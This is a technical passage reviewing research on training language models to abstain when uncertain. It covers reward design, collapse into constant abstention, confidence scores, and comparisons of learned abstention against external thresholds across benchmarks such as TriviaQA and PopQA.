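Zhang and colleagues also tried lower rewards for abstaining with Qwen2.5-7B. At a = −1, an abstention is worth the same as an error, so the implied threshold is zero, and the models answered nearly everything. At a = −0.9, which implies a threshold of only 0.05, coverage dropped abruptly. Raising the reward from there to 0 made little difference.

### How the threshold drops out of the comparison

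Part of the explanation is that training compares responses only with others in the same group. Terven and colleagues show how this can remove the threshold entirely. Under their scoring rule, an abstention earns 0 and an answer earns c − τ, where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They subtract from each reward the mean reward of the other responses in the group. If all four responses in a group are answers, the advantage of the first is

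(c₁ − τ) − [(c₂ − τ) + (c₃ − τ) + (c₄ − τ)] / 3 = c₁ − (c₂ + c₃ + c₄) / 3.

The threshold cancels because every response pays it. If one of the four responses is an abstention, which doesn't pay τ, the threshold stays in:

| Group of four | Response | Advantage at τ = 0.60 | Advantage at τ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right, three wrong | Right answer | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| | Wrong answer | −0.33 | −0.33 |
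| One right, two wrong, one abstention | Right answer | +0.80 | +0.70 |
| | Wrong answer | −0.53 | −0.63 |
| | Abstention | +0.27 | +0.57 |

A model that rarely abstains therefore rarely receives any information about the threshold. If it abstains in 5% of its responses to a question, 81% of groups of four responses contain no abstention, compared with 66% of groups of eight.

Terven and colleagues tested whether larger groups and more varied thresholds help by training adapters for Qwen3-14B on 504 TriviaQA questions, with the threshold stated in the prompt. They tried three changes, with three training runs for each, and measured the average score at two thresholds they hadn't used in training.

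| Change | Mean gain in score | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of eight instead of four | +0.008 | −0.023 to +0.034 |
| Three thresholds per question instead of one | +0.010 | −0.025 to +0.057 |
| Penalty that follows the stated threshold instead of a fixed 0.75 | +0.036 | −0.022 to +0.084 |

All three intervals include zero, and for each change at least one of the three runs showed a loss. Three runs are also too few to rule out useful gains.

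Training taught the model to abstain. Coverage fell from 79% to between 28% and 46%, depending on the version, and selective risk fell from 43% to between 22% and 31%. But coverage barely changed with the stated threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, coverage fell by 2.0 points when the penalty varied with the threshold and by 2.2 points when the penalty was fixed.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes still more information. Under TruthRL's reward, a group of three wrong answers and one abstention gets advantages of −0.58 for each wrong answer and +1.73 for the abstention, whether a is 0 or −0.9. The difference in reward is smaller at a = −0.9, but the division rescales it to the same size. The value of a affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. This could explain why coverage dropped so abruptly at a = −0.9,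 but it can't explain the results for Qwen3-14B, because Terven and colleagues turned the division off.

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where answers have become so rare that a group of n responses contains at most one. A single answer then has an advantage of √(n − 1) if right and −√(n − 1) if wrong, whatever the penalty for errors, so training encourages answering whenever η, the probability that an answer is right, exceeds 0.5. With a penalty of 4.5, Chow's threshold is 0.82, but training would still push the model to answer a question with η = 0.6.

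### Collapse into constant abstention

Che and colleagues' main result concerns a worse failure, in which the model stops answering even questions it can answer well. They describe the decision as a gate that opens with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is a learned number. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L and an abstention earns 0, so the expected reward for answering is m = (1 + L)η − L. Training changes v at a rate proportional to

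p(1 − p) × [m − β(v − v₀)],

where v₀ is the starting value of v and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The term m pushes the gate open or shut, and the β term pulls it back towards its starting position. The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 tries. As answers become rare, the reward and the pull towards the starting model fade together.

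If each question had its own gate, this would do little harm. Each v would settle at v₀ + m/β, which for small β means answering when m is positive, as Chow's rule requires. The harm arises when questions share a gate. Suppose L = 4.5, and η is 0.9 on half the questions (the easy ones) and 0.2 on the other half (the hard ones). Answering gains 0.45 on average on an easy question and loses 3.4 on a hard one. If the gate doesn't yet separate them well, closing it for both avoids a much larger loss on the hard questions than the gain it gives up on the easy ones. By the time the model could learn to tell them apart, it seldom answers either kind, and training has almost stopped. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from well below zero towards zero, which looks like steady improvement in the training log.

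The KL penalty is too weak to prevent the model from learning never to answer. If the starting model answers 88% of both kinds of question, never answering has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With a β of 0.05, at the top of the usual range, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.1 points per question, while never answering raises it by 1.3. If the divergence were measured in the opposite direction, the penalty would be infinite for a model that never answered.

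The proof makes three main assumptions:

- answering every question loses reward on average;
- the questions share a gate that reads a bounded signal;
- abstaining is one of the actions the model can take during training.

Within the class of models they analyse, removing any one of these prevents the collapse.

Che and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model had to start each response with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for abstaining. They mixed easy and hard questions so that answering everything would lose reward. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so lost knowledge can't explain these wrong decisions, which were very far from the threshold.

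A control removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else the same. The median probability of answering stayed at 1.000, so the hard questions had caused the collapse on the easy ones. The paper also reports that the reward gradient was zero after the collapse, but this is weak support for the theory because any batch without an answer gives a zero reward gradient. The near-zero gradient of the KL penalty is more informative. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten updates. It recovered after more than 6,000 updates, with the median back at 1.0 but the mean at only 0.65.

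Zhang and colleagues cite this analysis in discussing the narrow coverage of abstention-trained models. But the analysis predicts coverage close to zero, and TruthRL models had coverage between 19% and 92%. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL's training data may not satisfy their condition that answering everything loses reward. That can't be the whole explanation, because on PopQA, Qwen2.5-7B was wrong 53% of the time even on the 37% of answers in which it was most confident. Answering everything would therefore clearly lose reward at a = 0, yet TruthRL still answered about 20% of the questions. The proof also assumes a single shared gate, which a model that writes free-form abstentions may not have, and Che and colleagues did not test free-form abstention.

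### Adjusting the reward during training

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, say the fixed reward for abstaining is at fault. They gave right answers a reward of 1, wrong answers 0 and abstentions a fixed amount in between, which is also the implied threshold. They object that abstaining gets a negative advantage when the model does well on a question and dominates training when the model does badly. This is largely what should happen under Chow's rule. If the threshold is 0.8 and the model gets a question right 90% of the time, training should discourage abstention.

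Their stronger evidence is that training can go too far. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on hard mathematics with a fixed reward of 0.5 or more, abstention rose to 100%. UCPO replaces the fixed reward in two steps. It first standardises the answers only against other answers. It then gives each abstention the advantage of a right answer multiplied by

γ = [W / (U + W)] × (1 − U) − [R / (R + W)] × U,

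where R, W and U are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the group. The first term encourages abstention when errors are common compared with abstentions, and the second discourages it as abstentions and accuracy rise.

The table gives coverage and selective risk for Llama, calculated from the published scores on MATH500 (competition mathematics) and a corrected version of MMLU.

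| Abstention reward | MATH500: coverage | MATH500: risk | MMLU: coverage | MMLU: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0.2 | 69% | 59% | 100% | 28% |
| Fixed, 0.5 | 28% | 42% | 83% | 21% |
| Fixed, 0.8 | 13% | 43% | 83% | 23% |
| UCPO | 74% | 39% | 74% | 19% |

On MATH500, the model trained with UCPO answered more questions than any model trained with a fixed reward, and made fewer errors among them. On MMLU, it had lower risk but also lower coverage, so these figures don't show that it was better at choosing which questions to answer. The fixed rewards also changed coverage on MATH500 a lot and in the intended direction, unlike TruthRL's rewards on factual questions.

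UCPO's formula doesn't account for how harmful an error is. If the accuracy of a model's answers to a question stays fixed and the groups are large, training settles where γ is zero. The model then abstains 22% of the time on questions it answers with 90% accuracy, 44% at 50%, and 72% at 10%. It is more likely to abstain than to answer when its accuracy is below about 38%. The method sets this threshold instead of letting developers choose it, so it is the same for a quiz as for a medical service.

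It also discards every group that lacks either a right or a wrong answer. Questions that the model never gets right therefore don't directly train it to abstain, even though η is furthest below the threshold on them. This may explain why Qwen2.5-7B, which Zhang and colleagues trained with UCPO, answered more often on PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, than on Natural Questions, which is easier for it. The model answered 37% of PopQA questions and got 61% of those wrong, but it answered only 15% of the questions in Natural Questions.

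Developers can also train a separate model for each penalty. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and vary the penalty for an error. They report a trade-off across the resulting models between answering more and making fewer errors, on both mathematics and medical questions. This conflicts with TruthRL's narrow range. The subject matter may explain the difference, since Zeng and colleagues' fixed rewards also had a large effect on mathematics, but the models and penalties differed too.

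When a model abstains, a system can pass the question to another model or ask the same model again. Asking again partly undoes the abstention. A model that declines a question 90% of the time has a 65% chance of answering it at least once in ten independent tries.

### Training the confidence instead of the decision

Che and colleagues' proposed repair removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence s, and an external threshold decides afterwards which answers to release. The reward is

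k × c + 1 − (c − s)²,

where c is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and k is the weight on correctness. The last part is the Brier score turned into a reward, which is highest on average when s equals η. There is no gate to close, so the reward for better confidence doesn't fade when the model becomes cautious.

The correctness term is essential because without it, a model with accurate confidence could earn more by getting hard questions wrong more reliably. Its average reward would be 0.79 at η = 0.3 and 0.91 at η = 0.1. With k = 2, the value used in the experiments, the rewards are 1.39 and 1.11, so the higher η earns more. Any k above 1 makes the average reward increase with η over its whole range.

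In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage of the easy questions rose from 47% to about 80%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model, coverage reached 98%. The confidence came from a linear probe on the model's activations, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to state its confidence in words.

Luo and colleagues do train stated confidence, but they reward its ranking. Their method, RLSR, pools N responses to many questions and sorts them from least to most confident. A response at position r gains or loses

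1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1),

depending on whether it is right or wrong. With ten responses, the stakes are 0.10 for the least confident, 0.65 for the fifth and 2.93 for the most confident. These are the weights that errors have in the AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, apart from a constant factor.

At a given position, the expected reward is 2η − 1 times the stake, where η is the probability of success. This reward therefore has its own threshold at η = 0.5. Above it, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence is as high as possible, whether η is 0.6 or 0.95. Training on this reward strongly encourages a model to separate probable successes from probable failures, but gives it much less incentive to rank the probable successes correctly among themselves.

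RLSR nevertheless gave the best rankings in their tests. The table shows AURC (lower is better) for Qwen2.5-7B after training on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, or on BigMath, a mathematics set.

| Training reward | HotPotQA: familiar tests | HotPotQA: other tests | BigMath: familiar tests | BigMath: other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
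| Correctness only | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

Better answers don't explain all of this. On HotPotQA questions that all three trained models got right, or all got wrong, RLSR's average confidence was 0.89 for right answers and 0.52 for wrong ones. With the Brier reward, the averages were 0.45 and 0.39. RLSR's confidence was less well calibrated on those tests, as expected from a reward that depends only on order.

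Luo and colleagues then applied the HotPotQA models to MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with a target of 75% accuracy. The models got 57% to 59% right when they answered everything. With a threshold chosen on 1,272 other questions, RLSR answered 38 of the 1,273 test questions (3.0%) and got 30 right (78.9%), while the model trained with the Brier reward answered 18 (1.4%) and got 13 right (72.2%). RLSR's result is compatible with a true accuracy of about 64% to 89%, so it doesn't establish that the model meets the target.

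## Learned abstention against an external threshold at equal coverage

Training a model to abstain also sets how often it abstains. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, models trained with R-Tuning, TruthRL or UCPO answered between 15% and 92% of questions, depending on the method, the starting model and the question set. Such a model may have a low error rate because it decides better when to abstain, gives better answers, or answers fewer questions.

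No single score over all questions separates these explanations, because every such score assigns a value to abstaining. Accuracy counts an abstention as an error, while the marginal error rate, often called the hallucination rate, counts it as a success. Accuracy minus the marginal error rate scores it halfway between a correct answer and an error. In the earlier example, the model that answers 80% of questions does better than the one that answers 5% on accuracy and on this difference (64 points against 4.9), but worse on the marginal error rate. Selective risk ignores abstentions, so it doesn't reflect the 5% model's low coverage.

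Zhang and colleagues compare selective risk at matched coverage. If the trained model answers 73% of questions, the competing system releases only the 73% of its answers with the highest confidence.

### Splitting the risk

Suppose the starting model answers all N questions and gets a share r₀ of them wrong. A method that answers only a share c can reduce the number of errors by changing answers or by withholding them. Let F be the number of wrong answers it corrects, B the number of right answers it spoils, and D the number of abstentions on questions that the starting model got wrong. The errors that remain are

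r₀N − (F − B) − D.

Dividing by the cN questions answered gives

risk = r₀/c − (F − B)/(cN) − [(1 − c)/c] × D/[(1 − c)N].

The second term is the gain from better answers. The last fraction, D/[(1 − c)N], is the rejection precision, the share of abstentions on questions the starting model got wrong. When two methods are applied to the same model at the same coverage, r₀/c and (1 − c)/c are the same for both, so any difference in risk must come from the answers or the rejection precision.

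The table works through 100 invented questions, 40 of which the starting model gets wrong. Each system answers 70 and abstains on 30.

| System | Abstentions on wrong answers | Net answers corrected | Errors left | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External threshold, weak score | 15 of 30 | 0 | 25 | 36% |
| External threshold, strong score | 25 of 30 | 0 | 15 | 21% |
| Learned abstention | 25 of 30 | 4 (6 corrected, 2 spoiled) | 11 | 16% |

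Learned abstention looks much better at abstaining than the weak score, but it abstains only as well as the strong score. Its whole advantage over the strong score comes from four better answers.

The factor (1 − c)/c, where c is coverage, matters when reading averages. At 20% coverage it equals 4, so a one-point gain in rejection precision lowers risk by four points. At 90% coverage, the same gain lowers risk by about a tenth of a point.

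The split is exact, but it scores abstentions against the starting model's answers. If training turns a correct answer into a wrong one and the model then abstains on that question, the abstention is right for the trained model but lowers its rejection precision. Abstaining on a question that the model has learned to answer raises rejection precision. The two terms therefore don't cleanly separate training's effect on what the model knows from its effect on when the model abstains.

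### TruthRL and three confidence scores

Zhang and colleagues applied the split to TruthRL with an abstention reward of 0. They did this with Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, for nine settings in total. The competing systems left the starting model unchanged and applied an external threshold to the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, to P(True), or to semantic entropy over ten sampled answers.

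The table adds what random abstention would achieve, and some of the risks, calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Rejection precision, mean of nine settings | Rejection precision, Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA | Risk, Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random abstention | 55% | 40% | 40% |
| Answer probability | 59% | 44% | 38% |
| P(True) | 75% | 75% | 26% |
| Semantic entropy | 85% | 87% | 22% |
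| TruthRL | 84% | 86% | 16% |

Answer probability did barely better than chance here. The models reasoned step by step before answering, and the score measured the answer's probability given that reasoning. Once the reasoning settles on a name, that name is very probable in the final answer whether or not it is right, which may explain the poor result. If TruthRL had been compared with this score alone, it would have appeared much better at selecting which questions to abstain on.

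Semantic entropy removes that gain on average. The improvement in TruthRL's answers remains, and it lowered risk by 5.1 points on average and by 1.2 to 9.1 points in individual settings. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar 2023 finding by Feng and colleagues that the gains from learned rejection in classification could come from a stronger classifier.

The averages are nearly equal, but the result reversed in one setting. On PopQA, Qwen3-8B trained with TruthRL answered only 20% of questions and had a risk of 31.5%, against 28.5% for the unchanged model with an external threshold on semantic entropy. Semantic entropy had a rejection precision one point higher, which at that coverage lowers risk by four points, more than the 1.2 points that TruthRL gained from better answers. TruthRL had the lower risk in the other eight settings.

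### Accuracy training, then an external threshold

If TruthRL's advantage lies mainly in its answers, a model trained only for accuracy should be able to match it when an external threshold decides when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues call this combination TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They trained each starting model on the same questions as the abstention methods, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. They then applied the threshold to either semantic entropy or the output of a probe of the model's activations at the end of its response.

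Each row of the table compares systems at the coverage of the method in the first column. The figures are selective risks averaged over the nine settings.

| Learned abstention | Its own risk | Starting model, semantic entropy | Accuracy training, semantic entropy | Accuracy training, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, a = −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
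| TruthRL, a = 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, a = +0.5 | 28.1% | 31.4% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

An external threshold on the untrained model beats R-Tuning and UCPO by more than five points. For R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues counted "I am unsure" as an abstention and didn't use the probability of "sure" as an adjustable score, so the comparison tests R-Tuning's written decision, not the best use of its training.

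The result against TruthRL is closer. TAPS with a probe had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average across all 27. Most of that advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where TAPS had the lower risk in all nine comparisons, by 5.1 points on average. On the other two models, it had the lower risk in only eight of 18, and its risk was 0.3 points higher on average. TruthRL had also improved the answers of Qwen3-8B by only about 3 points, compared with about 6 for the other two. The 27 comparisons are not independent, since the three abstention rewards produced models with much the same coverage. TAPS therefore seems roughly equal to TruthRL on two models and better on one, and its coverage remains adjustable.

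Grading errors are large compared with a gap of 1.5 points. The language model that graded the test answers agreed with human labels on 91% of 300 outputs, and 25 of its 27 mistakes failed to credit a correct answer. These mistakes were about equally common for the starting models, the accuracy-trained models and TruthRL, so they inflate the reported risks without obviously favouring either side.

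Accuracy training raised accuracy in every setting, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but it often made the model's own confidence less informative, especially in Llama. At R-Tuning's coverage on TriviaQA, Llama's risk with semantic entropy rose from 7.1% before accuracy training to 9.7% after it. A plausible reason is that training concentrates probability on a single answer, so that ten samples agree even when they are wrong. In the same setting, a probe fitted afresh to the trained model lowered risk from 8.2% to 6.0%, so the activations still contained information about correctness that agreement between samples no longer reflected as well.

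Zhang and colleagues also combined the two approaches by fitting a probe to the answers TruthRL gave. On Qwen3-8B, the combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage on Natural Questions and PopQA. TAPS did better near TruthRL's coverage, and the two performed almost equally on TriviaQA. Learned abstention may therefore add something the probe does not capture. But a threshold applied after TruthRL can only withhold more answers, because the model produced no answers to the questions on which it abstained.

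### Better selection with the same answers

Terven and colleagues improved the confidence score without changing the model's answers. Qwen3-14B wrote four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and they trained a separate adapter, which they call a selector, on these 8,000 labelled examples to predict whether an answer was right. The selector takes the question and the proposed answer as input, but not the reference answer. They calibrated its output on 500 other questions and compared it with the original model's calibrated P(True) at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

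Averaged over the two thresholds, coverage on 2,000 test questions rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, and the pooled error rate among the released answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. The separate results are more informative:

| Threshold | Original score: coverage | Original score: risk | Selector: coverage | Selector: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 40% | 23.0% | 41% | 16.2% |
| 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% (two answers) | 21% | 11.3% |

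At a threshold of 0.65, the two systems happen to have almost equal coverage, so the seven-point fall in risk comes entirely from better selection of which answers to release. At 0.85, the system using the original score released two of 2,000 answers, and nearly all of the increase in average coverage comes from this threshold.

The original system's fault was largely poor ranking, which better calibration couldn't fix. When Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 examples only to refit the curve that converts the original P(True) into a probability, the results barely changed, so the extra labels don't explain the gain. Unlike that curve, the selector can reorder the answers, and it raised the ROC AUC from 0.78 to 0.85.

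The reinforcement-learning models and the selector can also be compared at nearly equal coverage. On a panel of 200 TriviaQA questions with a threshold of 0.75, the models trained with groups of eight responses answered 33.8% of questions and got 29.6% of those wrong. The selector released answers to 33.5% and got 10.9% of those wrong. Training data may account for part of this difference, since the selector learned from 2,000 questions and the reinforcement-learning runs used 504. The selector still took less time to train, with three runs totaling 1.9 hours, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs. Preparing the shared training and test answers took another 1.8 hours.

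Terven and colleagues graded answers by exact match, which marks many correct phrasings wrong. A reviewer checked 150 responses, chosen to cover different kinds of case, and judged 40 of the 62 that exact matching had marked wrong to be right. Applying these corrections reduced the selector's advantage in average score only slightly, from 0.0183 to 0.0180 points per question. On Natural Questions, the selector still scored below a system that never answers, because of problems transferring scores and thresholds between datasets.

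### An external threshold with labels from the test questions

Moon gave the external threshold nearly ideal conditions. The 12 small checkpoints first answered 500 questions without the option to abstain. Moon then converted their P(True) scores into probabilities, using labels from the same 500 questions but never the label of the question being scored. The system released an answer when this probability exceeded the threshold. Moon compared the results with the checkpoints' own decisions under the prompt that asked for either an answer or "I abstain".

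| Threshold | Coverage: model decides | Coverage: external | Accuracy of answers: model decides | Accuracy of answers: external | External advantage in score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.067 (0.049 to 0.082) |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.004 (−0.004 to 0.010) |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | 0.006 (0.001 to 0.011) |

The score is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and the threshold value for an abstention. The external threshold has a clear advantage at 0.5, where it improved the scores of all 12 checkpoints. At 0.75 the result is uncertain, and at 0.9 the advantage is small. Regrading two or three replies per checkpoint in the models' favour would erase the differences at both 0.75 and 0.9.

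Moon also compared the two at equal coverage, by selecting the answers with the highest P(True) until there were as many as the checkpoint had chosen to give. Accuracy was 2 to 4 points higher with P(True), but every interval for the difference included zero. The checkpoints answered only about 40 of the 500 questions on average, so this test could easily miss a real difference. It still suggests that the external threshold did better at 0.5 because the models chose reasonably good questions to answer, but far too few for a threshold that low.

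### Separate models for separate penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues report a result that favours learned abstention. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, with a separate model for each penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 points per error. They compared these with one model trained to state its confidence, with a threshold applied to that number. Its training followed RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), which MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* presents as a remedy for models that sound equally certain whether they are right or guessing. The two approaches scored the same when errors carried no penalty, but the separately trained models scored higher when there was one, especially when it was large.

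Raising the training penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all questions, while right answers fell from 88.6% to about 63%. If the answers didn't otherwise change, only about a quarter of the abstentions fell on questions the model would have got wrong. That rejection precision is very low, but abstaining this often can still be good policy, because per 100 questions the model loses about 26 points for right answers and saves about 86 points in penalties. Chow's threshold here is 91%, so even a perfect rule would abstain when the model had an 85% chance of answering correctly. Rejection precision can compare two systems at the same coverage, but it doesn't measure how many decisions were right for a given threshold.

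Mohamadi and colleagues compared scores rather than risk at equal coverage, so their result does not show whether the separately trained models ranked their answers better, answered better, or abstained at a more suitable rate. Stated confidence is also only one possible signal for a threshold, and it is unknown how a probe or a trained selector would have done on the same problems.

Their method is also less flexible. When they trained a single model with the penalty stated in the prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points over the range of penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models. The separate model trained for a given penalty was the best at that penalty in only three of five cases, although the others were close.

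### The score, the threshold and the training

A badly placed threshold is the easiest of these faults to repair, and Moon's result at 0.5 shows how large the resulting loss can be. Once the threshold is outside the model and fitted to suitable labels, most of the remaining loss must come from the score or from real uncertainty about the answers. Moon calculated how much a perfect selector, which releases exactly the right answers, would gain over never answering. The external threshold achieved 39% of that gain at 0.5, 10% at 0.75 and 2% at 0.9. No real score could close the whole gap if some answers have an η between 0 and 1, but the figures leave much room for better scores, especially at strict thresholds.

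Training can fail even when its labels come from a usable score. Moon's first OLMo 3 adapters, which learned from recalibrated P(True) at two thresholds, earned 60% as much as an external threshold on P(True) at 0.5, 20% at 0.6 and 10% at 0.75, though the last figure is very uncertain. Part of the shortfall may arise because the adapters had to decide before writing an answer, while P(True) is computed from a finished one. The adapters fell short by 0.003 to 0.022 points per question against an external threshold on a score that also came before the answer, compared with 0.033 to 0.068 against P(True). Learned abstention did better on mathematics problems, perhaps partly because a model that reasons at length before it decides has more evidence to use.

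Almost all the evidence for external thresholds comes from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and questions that take a few words to answer. Zhang and colleagues leave larger models, retrieved documents and agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) to future work. Moon's exploratory tests of two models with 32 billion parameters suggest that size could change the ranking. At a threshold of 0.75, OLMo 2 32B scored 0.833 with its own decisions and 0.826 with the external threshold. OLMo 3.1 32B scored 0.785 when the prompt specified the abstention reply and 0.757 with the external threshold. Each score is a single estimate on 500 questions, and a model that never answered would score 0.75.

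## Counting errors by distance from the threshold

Comparing systems at equal coverage shows which one makes fewer errors, but not whether the errors come from questions close to the threshold or far from it. Finding that out requires estimating η for each question and comparing the estimate with the system's decision.

### How to run the test

A direct test would take four steps:

1. Forbid the model to abstain, sample many answers to each question, and take the share of right answers as an estimate of η.
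2. Let the system answer or abstain at a known threshold τ, and record its decisions.
3. Sort the questions into bands by how far the estimated η lies above or below τ.
4. In each band, count the wrong decisions, the wrong answers given and the right answers withheld, along with the total number of questions.

Sampling noise can put questions near the threshold in the wrong band, but it rarely misplaces questions far from it, as with training labels based on ten samples. A modest number of samples can therefore show whether a system makes wrong decisions far from the threshold, but it gives only a rough count of wrong decisions near it.

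Sampling also gives every repeated misconception an estimated η of zero, which puts it in the lowest band. The alternative is to group questions by confidence score and measure accuracy in each group, but this gives only an average η, which can hide a mixture of high and low values.

The count also depends on what counts as an abstention. Moon coded replies with both a grading model and a first-sentence rule. At a stated threshold of 0.75, the grading model classified 143 of 1,000 replies from the released OLMo 3 7B as abstentions that the rule classified as answers. When Moon forced OLMo to answer those 143 questions, it got 18% right. The rule would therefore count many of these replies as wrong decisions far below the threshold, while the grading model would count them as correct abstentions.

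None of the abstention experiments described so far reports a full count of errors by distance from the threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* relates decisions to the distance between the stated threshold and the model's confidence. Its fitted curve for Gemma 3 27B has a policy temperature of 16.6 percentage points, and implies that the model abstains on roughly a third of questions when its confidence is 90% and the threshold is 50%. But Gemma's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, so a question with confidence 40 points above the threshold may not have an η above it.

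*BARS* (2026), which studies when to stop sampling and either answer or refuse, comes closer. On artificial data, where the true distribution of answers is known, the paper measures how often its rules refuse wrongly. That distribution isn't known for real questions, so the paper instead takes 16 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 80 questions from GSM8K and 80 from MATH, and counts the refused questions on which the most common answer was right. It doesn't sort these questions by η.

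### Comparing free and forced answers

Running a model once with the option to abstain and once without it takes less compute, but it estimates only the average η over all the questions the model declined. In Kalai and colleagues' results for GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, forbidding abstention raised right answers by 5.8 percentage points and wrong ones by 55.9. If the model's accuracy on the questions it had already answered didn't change, about 9% of the forced answers were right. Given that average, at most 19% of the declined questions can have had an η of 0.5 or more.

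Only 43% of the answers GPT-5-mini chose to give were right, so at a threshold of 0.5 its wrong decisions were mostly answers it should have withheld. The four larger models in the same study also answered too often. Their negative scores imply that more than 25% of the answers they chose to give were wrong at a stated threshold of 0.75, and more than 10% at 0.9.

A similar calculation works for true-or-false questions. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, compared abstention with lost accuracy on tasks with an "Unknown" option. Across six combinations of model and data set, each 10-point rise in abstention went with a 5.6-point fall in accuracy. If an abstention counts as an error and the other answers stay the same, about 56% of the withheld answers would have been right, close to the 50% expected from guessing.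 Abstaining on such questions is right at a threshold of 0.75 and, on average, slightly wrong at 0.5.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) summarises the relation between free and forced answers in one number, ρ. It gives each question two hidden scores, one for the tendency to refuse and one for the tendency to be wrong, and assumes that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model refuses when the refusal score passes one cut-off and errs when the other score passes a second cut-off, b. For a question with refusal score z, the chance of a right answer is then

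η(z) = Φ((b − ρz) / √(1 − ρ²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With an accuracy of 60% and ρ = 0.6, the chance is 97% at z = −2, 62% at z = 0 and 12% at z = 2. A single correlation is convenient for comparing models that refuse at different rates. But with a positive ρ, the formula makes η fall smoothly as the tendency to refuse rises. It assumes the pattern that a count by distance is supposed to check, so it can't reveal a cluster of false answers that the model is very reluctant to withhold.

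### Errors by band of confidence

Terven and colleagues published results at several thresholds for their selector, the separately trained scorer used to choose which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release. Every answer released at a threshold of 0.85 is also released at 0.65, so subtracting the 0.85 results from the 0.65 results gives the errors among answers scored between the two. The table shows this calculation for their full test sets, with Natural Questions scored using the calibration from TriviaQA.

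| Test set and score | Share of answers released at 0.65 | Share of their errors | Wrong answers in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 0.65–0.85 | 49% | 64% | 21% |
| TriviaQA, above 0.85 | 51% | 36% | 11% |
| Natural Questions, 0.65–0.85 | 71% | 78% | 51% |
| Natural Questions, above 0.85 | 29% | 22% | 34% |

On TriviaQA, the errors cluster near the threshold. But calibrated scores alone would produce this pattern, since 15% to 35% of answers scored between 0.65 and 0.85 should be wrong, and at most 15% of those scored above 0.85. The observed error rates fall within these ranges. At τ = 0.65, answering was therefore the right choice on average in both bands, so these errors are not evidence that the model was wrong to answer.

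On Natural Questions, answering in the lower band was the wrong decision on average, since only 49% of answers were right and the threshold required 65%. Above 0.85, 66% were right, which barely justifies answering at τ = 0.65 and is 19 points too low at τ = 0.85.

A smaller test used the same 200 questions from each data set at six thresholds, which allows narrower bands. The counts below are reconstructed from the published percentages and sum the results of three selectors trained with different random seeds.

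| Score | Errors if calibrated | TriviaQA: wrong / released | Natural Questions: wrong / released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60–0.65 | 35–40% | 8 / 20 (40%) | 2 / 10 (20%) |
| 0.65–0.75 | 25–35% | 14 / 53 (26%) | 16 / 29 (55%) |
| 0.75–0.85 | 15–25% | 14 / 88 (16%) | 13 / 38 (34%) |
| 0.85–0.90 | 10–15% | 7 / 51 (14%) | 4 / 12 (33%) |
| 0.90–0.95 | 5–10% | 1 / 54 (2%) | 3 / 10 (30%) |
| Above 0.95 | under 5% | 0 / 8 (0%) | 2 / 3 (67%) |

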